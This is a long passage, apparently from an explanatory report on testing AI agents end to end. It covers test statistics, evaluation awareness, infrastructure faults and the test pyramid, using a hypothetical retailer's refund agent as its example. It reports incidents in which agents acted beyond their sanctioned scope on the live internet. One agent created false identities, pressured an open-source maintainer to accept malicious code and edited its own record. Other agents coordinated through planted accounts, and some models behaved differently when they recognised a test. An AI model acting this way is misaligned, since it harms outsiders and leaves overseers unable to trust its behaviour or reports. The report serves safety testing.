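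The gap also depends on what counts as a violation. In eight of Qwen3.8-27B's 14 runs, the agent tried to carry out a transaction before the customer had approved it, and the system rejected the attempt. *CRM-Agent-Bench* likewise fails a run for a forbidden action even if the tool blocked it. This is a sensible way to grade a model, because the model may later be used with a tool that has weaker checks. In a test of the assembled system, though, a blocked attempt means that the safeguard worked and no harm followed. The retailer would do better to count these attempts separately, as near misses, because they show how much it relies on the safeguard.

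Separate verdicts also make results easier to interpret. In a banking task from *CXBench* (2026), the agent must dispute a payment. The outcome check passes if the agent files the dispute for the right transaction with the right details, even if it didn't first give the customer the required disclosures. A separate grader judges the process.

Trajectory scoring becomes unfair when a tester insists on one correct path. For example, an agent can reasonably look up an order before or after reading the refund policy. Singapore AISI recommends checking the exact sequence only when the company has fixed the workflow in advance. For agents with more freedom, it prefers checking milestones and the state of the records. Zhao and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each task to prove that the task was possible, but they did not require agents to follow it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 191 tool calls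 on average, compared with 112 in the reference solutions. Stopping each run at one and a half times the reference number would have reduced its success rate from 43.3% to 6.7%.

Both benchmarks use the methods of end-to-end testing, with simulated customers, working tools and checks on the records. But they are closer to model evaluations, because the researchers compared models in a standard environment that no company has deployed. Their numbers are good evidence about scoring methods, but they don't measure how often the retailer's own agent splits refunds.

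### When several agents interact

Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute treat single agents as building blocks. An organisation has to deal with each agent's failures before it can manage a group of agents, so individual tests remain necessary. They then examine failures that arise only between agents. For example, the agents' messages may drift into a form people can no longer follow, or the agents may work too fast for human overseers to keep up.

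A short test with one request and one reply is unlikely to reveal either problem. Testers would need to run the agents together for many rounds, save the messages between them as well as the final records, and have people try to supervise at a realistic pace. Reid and colleagues don't offer a finished procedure for this. Their recommended controls depend on filling gaps in method, and they list the evaluation of multi-agent systems as one of those gaps.

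The oracle also has to change. If the retailer had a second agent handle gift cards, each agent could pay out $175 for the same complaint and still pass its own end-to-end test. To find the unapproved $350 total, a tester has to run both agents on the same complaint and add up their payouts.

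## What a passed end-to-end test shows

Suppose the retailer runs 100 simulated conversations through its refund agent, adds up the unapproved payments for each order, and finds no total above $200. The agent may still split refunds. If it does so in 0.5% of conversations, the probability that the fault appears in none of the 100 runs is 0.995^100, or about 0.61, so the test is more likely to miss the fault than to find it. With 600 runs, the probability of missing it falls to about 0.05.

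### How many runs are enough

If an agent fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3/n

This is the highest failure rate that the tester can't rule out, at 95% confidence, after n runs without a failure.

| Runs without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Split refunds that this rate would mean in 10,000 conversations |
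|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

The true failure rate may be far lower, or zero. The bound means only that an agent with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of that size.

Small tests also measure consistency poorly. Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent's capability, meaning whether it can succeed under given conditions, from its reliability, meaning how consistently it succeeds over repeated trials. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of passing eight independent runs in a row (0.9^8). A retailer that accepts any agent with eight clean runs therefore has the same chance of accepting this one, which fails one customer in ten.

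The runs also have to resemble the agent's real work. If the tester gets her 600 runs by repeating ten scenarios sixty times each, she learns a lot about those ten customers but little about any others, so the 0.5% bound does not apply to the retailer's customers in general.

The count starts again after every repair, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, write that the only way to become confident in a repair seems to be running the software for a long time without seeing a failure. To claim a failure rate below 0.5% for the repaired agent, the tester needs 600 new runs without a failure.

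### Very low failure rates

For some systems, no affordable number of test runs can show that they are reliable enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Software that only just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Observing one failure would take an average of 1,141,550 years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

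Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate from the rate of improvement. By this estimate, engineers would have to remove 23 faults from one experimental program to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the program that vote on each output, which again relies on the versions failing independently. But in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, Knight and Leveson found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For an extremely reliable system, checking that the versions rarely fail together takes about as much testing as checking the system directly.

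These test times are enormous partly because a flight computer may process ten inputs a second and has to get a vast number of them right. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with only one input a month could in theory be tested to the same standard in 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. They consider this optimistic because slow systems usually need more time for each input.

The refund agent is also a slow system. If a simulated conversation takes two minutes and the retailer can run 100 at once, it can finish 300,000 conversations in about four days. If the retailer could pay for that many runs, it could support a claim that split refunds occur in at most one in 100,000 conversations. Testing a claim of one in a billion at the same rate would take more than a century.

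Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe after seeing a system work perfectly. They assumed an observer with no earlier knowledge of its failure rate, and found that the chance of another period t without failure, after a period t₀ without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore only 50%. The same calculation applies to runs instead of hours. After 600 clean conversations, the retailer has a 50% chance that the next 600 will all be clean, and a 95% chance of only about 32 more clean conversations in a row.

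Other evidence can justify more confidence. But Littlewood and Strigini show that to conclude from a thousand-hour test that a system will probably run for a million hours without failure, someone must essentially have believed this before the test began. A developer's good record does not justify such a strong belief, because it rests on few earlier products and the new one may differ from them. A mathematical proof can justify more confidence, but it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

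The retailer can still use a proof and a test together. The proof shows that a corrected approval rule enforces the $200 limit in every conversation, provided the rule receives the right order numbers and amounts. The test then only has to check whether the rule receives them, which is much easier than showing directly that a language model almost never splits a refund.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that the basic message of their earlier paper still held. They said that the limit to what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing can be done, and denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, but after enough runs, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted.

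Suppose the retailer's oracle misses one split refund in five at random. The bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, and 25% more runs bring it back down. But if the oracle checks each payment separately, it misses every split refund, and 300,000 clean runs provide no evidence about how often the agent splits refunds.

### Testing by condition

Of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed, six led to break-ins at real organisations, a rate of about 4 in 100,000. This rate averages over many exercises. Only runs with a working path to the internet could have harmed an outsider, and four of the six were attempts by the same model at the same exercise, whose fictional target shared its name with a real company.

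In the later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, by contrast, the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Anthropic doubts how far this result applies to the real world, but the two rates measure different things in any case. The first is how often harm occurred across all the exercises Anthropic happened to run, most of which lacked some of the necessary conditions, while the second is how often one model causes harm when those conditions are present.

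The refund agent shows how the two kinds of rate are connected. Suppose 5% of conversations concern a refund above $200, and the model splits a tenth of those refunds. The overall rate is then

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

This is the 0.5% from the earlier calculation. A tester who samples ordinary conversations needs 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a split refund. If she tests only refunds above $200, she needs about 30, because the chance of seeing no split refund in 30 runs is 0.9^30, or roughly 0.04. She can then multiply the rate she finds by the share of large refunds in the retailer's records to get the overall rate.

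Testing by condition also gives results that stay useful when the mix of customers changes. After Christmas, large refunds might make up 20% of conversations instead of 5%. The overall rate would then rise from 0.5% to 2% even though the agent's behavior had not changed, and a retailer that knew only the average would not expect this increase. A fraudster can raise the rate further by asking only for refunds above $200.

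A tester can only design tests for conditions that someone has named. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no solution within its scope. It has since added such a test but expects other gaps remain. The retailer could test the conditions from its hazard analysis separately and in pairs, and use some runs for conversations drawn at random from real records. These may include a condition that nobody named, but only if it is fairly common.

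### Realism and safety

A simulation contains only what its designers put into it. For example, the retailer's simulated payment tool may lack the delays that can let two payments through even with a corrected approval rule. Testing in the real environment avoids this problem, but any failure then affects real people.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test to compare two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to complete a hacking task. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran seven models 122 times in total and deliberately gave them live internet access, so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It also had the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off.

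Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

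Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. As with Anthropic's incidents, the average combines very different rates. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The remaining five models had no such run in 44, which is still consistent with a combined rate of up to about 7%.

The interval also assumes independent runs, but these were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same task, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. The interval therefore probably understates the uncertainty. Testers cannot reset the internet between runs, but they could avoid this problem by using separate simulations and resetting them after each run.

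The live connection revealed behaviour that a sealed range would probably have missed. A simulation contains a maintainer to deceive only if a designer thought to include one, and AISI writes that it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not clearly been necessary before. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, though in others the agent behaved the same way with the correct instructions. The rate therefore applies to this set-up, not to Mythos 5 in general.

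AISI now plans to limit which parts of the internet an agent can reach, monitor runs as they happen, and check that each task can be solved by the intended route. It admits that it had accepted the risk of open access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Limited access will be safer but less realistic, and the limits are hard to set. For example, an agent may need to download software from a public registry, but the registry also accepts uploads, which is how Mythos 5 distributed its malicious package in Anthropic's test.

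As an easier compromise, the retailer could let the agent handle real customers' messages for a month while a supervisor confirms every payment. The supervisor would see a split refund as two requests for $175 before any money left. But supervisors would be watching more closely than they will later, and customers would wait longer, so the trial would not show how the agent performs at normal speed with normal supervision.

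### When the model recognises the test

AISI does not know how far its agents understood that they were acting against real people. This uncertainty affects other tests too, because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Such a change in behaviour would weaken the bound of 3/n, which assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it will with customers.

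OpenAI has measured how often GPT-5.2 recognises that it is being tested. According to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks*, the rate was 99.72% in OpenAI's older evaluations and 5.12% in a new method that recreates the conditions of real use. GPT-5.2 mistook real users' messages for a test about 5.38% of the time, so by this measure the simulation was as convincing as real use. However, the figures come from the developer, and several newer models have replaced GPT-5.2.

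The result also depends on how researchers measure awareness. They can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, or look for a pattern in its internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use. They can also strengthen or suppress that pattern (steering) and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied all three methods to six openly available models and found that the results do not necessarily agree. In one family of models, awareness was present before any training to follow instructions. It grew during the first stage of that training and then stayed stable, while the effects of steering became stronger at every stage. So a tester who finds no mention of a test in an agent's transcript can't conclude that the model did not represent the situation as a test.

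Measurements of a single model can also conflict. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about that model, notes that Opus 4.8 more often mentioned being tested than Anthropic's other recent models did. Results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, indicated the opposite, and Anthropic appeared confident that the Petri result was wrong.

Recognising a test seems to have only a modest effect on a model's behaviour where researchers have tried to isolate it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Results on other evaluations changed little. Anthropic infers that the model may be somewhat more likely to assist misuse in real use than its tests suggest. But Anthropic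 also suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, even with real users. Suppressing the representations would then impair a useful ability instead of revealing how the model normally behaves.

Knowing that an environment is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Such a test may overstate the danger, since the models might have stopped in a real network. It may also understate the danger, since Mythos 5 had called the real internet a simulation.

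These findings make perfect scores hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. A result of 0% is consistent with a true rate of 3% if there were 100 cases, or 0.3% if there were 1,000. But the improvement over 48% is too large to be due to chance.

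It is less certain whether the result will carry over to real use. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises a test, possibly the same one, in which OpenAI planted a second, forbidden answer near some very difficult problems. Astra never tried to take it, but in at least half of the instances it reasoned about how it would be graded, so the post considers the clean result weak evidence. OpenAI has written that such reasoning could complicate oversight, since developers want a model to avoid harmful actions because it is well aligned, not because it expects to be graded.

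OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for Astra that evaluation awareness limits what the results show. It also reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The simulation covered a wider range of behaviour than the test with the 0% result, so the two results don't contradict each other. But halving the flags is a much smaller improvement than going from 48% to zero, and may be closer to what users will experience.

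The retailer can make its tests harder to recognise by using realistic names, order numbers and messages instead of customers called "Test User 7". It can also compare how often the model requests split refunds in tests and after launch. A large difference would be a warning, but the retailer would see it only once real customers were involved.

A model's awareness of being tested matters much less for safeguards in ordinary code. The approval rule doesn't change between the test and the shop, so it will hold the same payments in both if they arrive in the same way. The tester should therefore find out why a run passed. The pass depends on the model's good behaviour if the model never tried to split a refund, but not if it requested two payments of $175 and the rule held the second.

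### When the configuration changes

A test result applies to the configuration the tester ran, part of which may be outside the tester's control. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. All three came from the servers and software that run the models, so a company that had tested its product with Claude Sonnet 4 could get worse results in August without any change to the model or the company's code.

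The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

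A tester who sent 100 independent requests in early August would have had about a 45% chance (0.992^100) of missing this fault. Her chance of missing it might have been higher if she had sent them all in one conversation, because the routing was "sticky". Once a wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to receive the follow-up messages too, so she could have learned little more from a hundred messages than from one. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so tests through one service would not have shown what customers of another received.

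The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally made the model produce text that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious errors in code.

The third was an interaction between two software components. A model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and choosing among the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software on one type of chip sometimes dropped the most probable piece, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a second error, in which a faster, approximate method of finding the most probable pieces sometimes returned completely wrong results. This error could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were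 switched on.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. It writes that the evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final answer can therefore pass while the system is getting worse. The results also varied too much between runs to reveal a small decline. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them find the three faults, which produced different symptoms on different platforms.

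Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that more reliably distinguish working software from broken software, and by planning to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. The retailer could do the same on a smaller scale, for instance by sending a few test conversations through the live agent every hour, using a marked card that receives no real money. With 20 test conversations an hour, it would have a 97% chance of noticing within an hour a fault that affected 16% of conversations, if each one reached a server independently and the fault showed in the result. For a fault that affected 0.8% of conversations, it would need about 19 hours to reach a 95% chance. Anthropic still asks users to report bad answers because its evaluations and monitoring are not enough by themselves.

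## How testing effort is divided between parts and whole

After each repair, the retailer needs to run 600 new test conversations before it can again claim that its refund agent splits refunds in fewer than 0.5% of conversations. The staff who prepare and check those runs could spend the same hours testing the approval rule or the payment tool. Software teams have argued for years about how to divide testing time between the parts and the whole system. With AI, there is a second argument about how to divide it between models and the systems that companies build with them.

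### The test pyramid

Many software teams picture their tests as a pyramid. At the base are many unit tests, which each check a small piece of code in isolation and roughly correspond to component tests. Above them are fewer integration tests, and at the top are a small number of end-to-end tests. Wacker (2015) argued for this shape in *Just Say No to More End-to-End Tests*, a post on Google's testing blog, and suggested starting with 70% unit tests, 20% integration tests and 10% end-to-end tests, though the exact mix would differ between teams. Engineers call the opposite shape, with many end-to-end tests and few unit tests, an ice-cream cone.

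Wacker's example was a fictional team that relied on end-to-end tests. The team fixed bugs before they reached customers, but it finished its code a week late and worked a lot of overtime. *Ignore Google; Just Say Yes to End-to-End Tests* (2017), a rebuttal on a personal blog, quotes this outcome.

One of Wacker's complaints about end-to-end tests is that they are slow. A unit test takes less than a tenth of a second, so a developer can run hundreds of them before submitting a change. A reader replied that he had once run end-to-end tests on 300 machines at once and had results within 12 minutes of every change. Someone, evidently Wacker, answered that some teams can't even build their software in 12 minutes.

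End-to-end tests are also "flaky", meaning they sometimes fail when nothing is wrong with the software, for instance because a test server was down. When one fails because of a real fault, it doesn't show which part caused it. If a customer who should have received $120 receives $240, the cause could be the framework, the payment tool, the simulated customer or the oracle. But if the approval rule fails its own test, an engineer knows where to look. *Google Says No to More End-to-End Tests*, a short blog post, quotes what is probably Wacker's best argument, that a team should judge its tests by how well they help developers fix and prevent bugs, as well as by how many they find.

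Google's blog still supported some end-to-end testing. Bender (2016), in *Testing on the Toilet*, repeated that end-to-end tests are slower, flakier and more expensive to maintain, but called them a critical part of a balanced set of tests because they catch bugs that appear only across the whole system. Several of Wacker's readers made the same point. One observed that even perfectly written and tested code is useless if someone has connected it wrongly. Another had seen faults reach customers because the team ran out of time for its end-to-end tests, and the repairs cost far more than the tests would have.

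Wacker starts with unit tests and adds larger ones only where unit tests are clearly not enough. That is hard to judge for the refund agent, because its component tests all pass.

Wacker also asks whether it is worth taking twice as long to raise a product's quality from a B to an A. The answer depends on which faults separate the two grades. A team can reasonably release an app with a misplaced button and fix it a day later, but the retailer may never recover money it has sent to a fraudster.

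The pyramid fits an agent less well than it fits ordinary software, because the model has no specification precise enough for thousands of quick tests with one right answer each. Flakiness is also different, because a language model test that fails only sometimes may have found a real fault. Suppose the model splits a tenth of large refunds, so a test with a $350 return fails one time in ten. A team used to flaky tests might rerun each failure and ignore it if the second run passes, and would then notice the fault only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

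### A division for the refund agent

The retailer can avoid some of this trade-off by testing the agent with a scripted model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) adapts the pyramid to agents. It uses traces to record what the agent did, "mocking" to replace the model's responses with prepared ones so that every run is the same, and assertions to check the result automatically. In the paper's case studies, these techniques made it faster to find the cause of a failure and let the tests cover more of the agent. The paper leaves measurements of effectiveness and cost savings to future work.

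For the refund agent, a script could request two $175 payments for the same order. The test would take about a second, and if the corrected rule let the second payment through, an engineer would know the fault was not in the model. But a script can't show whether the real model ever splits a refund, and someone has to think of splitting before writing the script. The two kinds of test work best in sequence. An end-to-end run or a hazard analysis reveals the problem, and a scripted test then checks after every change that the problem has not returned.

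To decide which end-to-end tests are worth their cost, Wacker suggests imagining that the team may write only ten. The retailer's ten might be:

- the $350 coffee machine;
- the pans in four orders of $190;
- a purchase that a shop has partly refunded in cash;
- a payment tool that reports each payment late;
- a connection that drops just after a payment;
- an outdated refund policy in the search index;
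- a customer who attempts a jailbreak;
- the $120 headphones;
- the $480 television;
- a customer who paid with two cards and needs two refunds.

Suppose the retailer has 40 working days of staff time for testing. It could divide them like this, assuming as before that a conversation takes two minutes and that 100 can run at once:

| Kind of test | Amount | Example of a pass | Running time | Staff days |
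|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests of the five parts other than the model | 300 tests | The rule holds a payment of $201 | 30 seconds | 10 |
| Integration tests with a scripted model | 60 tests | The rule holds the second of two $175 payments | About a minute | 8 |
| End-to-end tests with simulated customers | The ten scenarios 30 times each, plus 600 varied conversations | The agent refunds $350 only after a supervisor approves | 18 minutes | 14 |
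| Rehearsal with real supervisors | One realistic queue of requests | A supervisor notices the empty box | One day | 4 |
| Checks after launch | Every order, every day | No order has more than $200 in unapproved refunds | Continuous | 4 |

No study has established that these proportions are right, but there is a reason for each. The component tests need few resources and catch faults that would otherwise waste end-to-end runs, so the team should start the conversations only once those tests pass. Thirty runs of a scenario will probably reveal a failure that occurs one time in ten. The end-to-end tests take the most staff time because someone has to build the simulated customers, the imitation payment tool and the oracle. Once those exist, 900 conversations take less than twenty minutes, so slowness is a weak objection to testing this agent end to end.

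A count of tests is a poor measure of where a team's effort goes. By number of runs, this division looks like an ice-cream cone, with most testing done end to end, but end-to-end tests with simulated customers take up about a third of staff time. One of Wacker's readers raised this problem, noting that fewer than a hundred end-to-end tests can cause more work than thousands of unit tests.

### Model or system

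*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" from "downstream" safety work. Traditional safety engineering is downstream because it assesses a system in the conditions where people will use it. Upstream work examines a general-purpose model apart from any one application, for instance to see whether it can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

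Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. A phishing email, for example, may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

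The split refund is similar, since a request to pay $175 is as ordinary as an email about a deadline. But Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. They also accept that a model should refuse to produce kinds of output that are harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that blanket statements excluding either kind are unhelpful.

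One good reason to test models separately is that the same model goes into many products. If a laboratory found that its model tends to split payments to stay below a limit, it could warn a hundred retailers that would otherwise each have to discover the problem alone. The warning would apply to all of them, although the rate the laboratory measured would not, because that rate depends on prompts and policies.

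The second reason applies to models whose weights anyone can download. Users can run these models without the developer's content filter or monitoring, so testing the developer's own product shows little about what those users can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, research has shown that a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. A useful test of such a model therefore has to measure what it can do after someone has removed its refusals.

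Narayanan and Kapoor would not object to that kind of test. They want red teams to find out what new attacks a model makes possible, so that others can prepare, and to stop asking whether it can be misused, since the answer is always yes. Both sides see a use for model tests, then, and disagree mostly about what a good result proves. If a laboratory shows that its model can't carry out a certain attack, the result holds for every product that adds nothing to the model's abilities. But when a model is capable of harm, the laboratory can't show that it will do none in a business whose rules the laboratory has never seen.

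Some later work extends the argument beyond the system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor draws a conclusion about the whole from one component. They apply the warning to tests of complete systems too, because risk also depends on how a company is run and because a model can cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it. For example, an end-to-end test of the refund agent may show that the rule holds back large payments, but not that anyone in the finance department reads the weekly totals.

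Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that interactions between a system's layers make it hard for auditors to decide whether testing the model is enough. They drew 43 audit requirements from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to comment on them. The practitioners supported all 43 and raised one more, about components that outside suppliers control. Nobody has yet tested whether audits that meet these requirements find more faults.

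### Making the system easier to test

The retailer can also spend some of its 40 days simplifying the agent, for example by giving it fewer permissions, so that there is less to test. Cutting an agent's tools from ten to six reduces the number of pairs that might interact badly from 45 to 15. If the payment tool blocked a second payment for the same return, the retailer would no longer need to know how often the model splits refunds within one return. However, customers who paid with two cards would have to wait for a supervisor.

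Looser coupling gives people and software time to react. Suppose the payment tool collected all refund requests for an hour before sending any money, a delay most customers would hardly notice. The approval rule would then apply to both $175 requests together, even if the second arrived late, and a supervisor could cancel them.

Independent safeguards help when one fails. After the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, where it needed several. But safety devices also add complexity, as Perrow warned. Suppose the retailer makes its content filter stricter, and the filter starts to remove order numbers from tool calls because it treats them as personal data. The approval rule can then no longer add up the payments for an order. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testing several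 safeguards together can reveal weaknesses even when each works correctly alone. A company that adds a safeguard therefore also needs new end-to-end tests.

A staged release limits the damage from faults the tests missed. If the retailer handles 10,000 conversations a month and the agent splits refunds in 0.5% of them, a full launch would produce about 50 split refunds in the first month. If only 5% of customers reached the agent, there would be two or three, and the chance of at least one would still be 92% (1 − 0.995^500). The retailer would notice them only if someone checked the total refunded on each order, so a staged release without monitoring mainly postpones the problem.

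Another of Wacker's readers would have teams that release software continuously spend half of their total effort on monitoring, because they gain more from fixing faults quickly than from making them rare. According to the reply under the post, monitoring does catch bugs that good tests miss, but a product has to reach a minimum quality before monitoring is useful. Monitoring for the refund agent also has to be fast. A daily check would find a split refund after the money had gone, but the same check could stop the refund if it ran during the one-hour delay.

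Simplification is the best use of effort when the retailer can remove a permission that customers rarely need. It works less well for a coding agent, which is useful largely because it can run almost any command. Its developers can confine it to an isolated copy of the files, but they still have to test what it does there.

### What developers and auditors do

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars by May 2026. They read the code, documentation and settings, and recorded which kinds of test each project contained.

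| Kind of test | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks, or adversarial and red-team exercises | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt injection, jailbreaks and similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

(In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page.)

Some of these projects carefully test the limits they place on their agents. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, has tests to check that it can't open prohibited sites and that it removes password fields before the model receives a page. Google's Gemini CLI has evaluations of whether the agent chooses the expected sequence of tools, which is closer to testing the whole system.

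The gap is widest for attacks that pass through several parts. Dai and colleagues found 45 projects in which untrusted text could lead to a sensitive action, and 44 of them (97.8%) had no test for such attacks. Browser Use is one of the 44, though it has other tests.

Safeguards were more common than tests of them, but they did not always cover every route. In 152 projects, an agent had several ways to do much the same thing, and 93.4% of these projects required some form of approval or authorisation. In 123 projects, an action that the software checks in one mode might be available without the check in another, such as an automatic mode. Gift cards would open such a route in the refund agent. Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to the thing it protects instead of to one route, and writing tests that fail when someone removes the control. The retailer could switch off its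 approval rule in the test environment and confirm that the coffee-machine test then fails.

These figures show which tests exist, not how well they work. Dai and colleagues present the risky paths as candidates for review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities. Companies may also run tests they don't publish. Well over half of the projects are agents for programming or for operating browsers and computers, and there is no separate category for customer service. The shares may therefore be different for agents like the retailer's.

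Auditors show a similar pattern. Davis and colleagues searched for audits that examine how an AI system's parts fit together or how the system fits its surroundings. Of 4,259 documents, 58 qualified. This small share doesn't measure neglect, because the total includes 1,443 duplicates and the search terms also match papers about using AI to audit something else. Of the 58, 65.5% propose or conceptualise an approach rather than apply an existing one. Only 10.3% assess whether the connections between components are compatible, and 6.9% assess whether someone has clear authority over decisions. One paper is presented as an audit of systems that diagnose skin cancer but reports only the accuracy of their models. The searches date from November 2024, so they miss nearly two years of work on agents.

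Davis and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Rismani and others, which found that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. This agrees with the other evidence that the full system gets less attention, but the study counted published measures, not hours of work, and one thorough end-to-end test can take longer than a dozen benchmarks.

Aerospace certification is stricter, requiring system-level tests for system-level faults, independent auditors, and a traceable process that follows a recognised standard. Most of the 58 AI audits had no independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. Davis and colleagues judged that the audits met the rule on system-level tests, because they had selected audits that look beyond the model. The skin-cancer paper suggests that this judgement is too lenient. The rule also does not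 guarantee safety, since the Boeing 737 MAX was certified under this regime before its two fatal crashes.

### What laboratories and governments do

The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process at its member companies. The companies first test whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, they add safeguards and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who can use it and what it can access.

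According to the Forum, developers test these safeguards both separately and together. Separate tests find problems earlier and show which safeguard is weak, while combined tests show more clearly how the system will behave in realistic use. The test pyramid follows the same reasoning. The Forum doesn't report how its members divide their time between the two, and its account covers only a few severe dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously.

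The US government has tried to combine the levels in one programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which NIST launched in 2024. Model testing checks whether an AI application has the abilities its developer claims, red teamers try to make it fail, and field testing examines what happens when people use it under ordinary conditions. With all three, an evaluator can see whether a weakness that red teamers found also appears in everyday use.

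The most specific rules are Anthropic's, issued in August 2026 for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, a test environment may connect only to the model. Before a series of runs, the evaluator should have the model inspect the environment's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. The evaluator should also confirm that the task can be solved.

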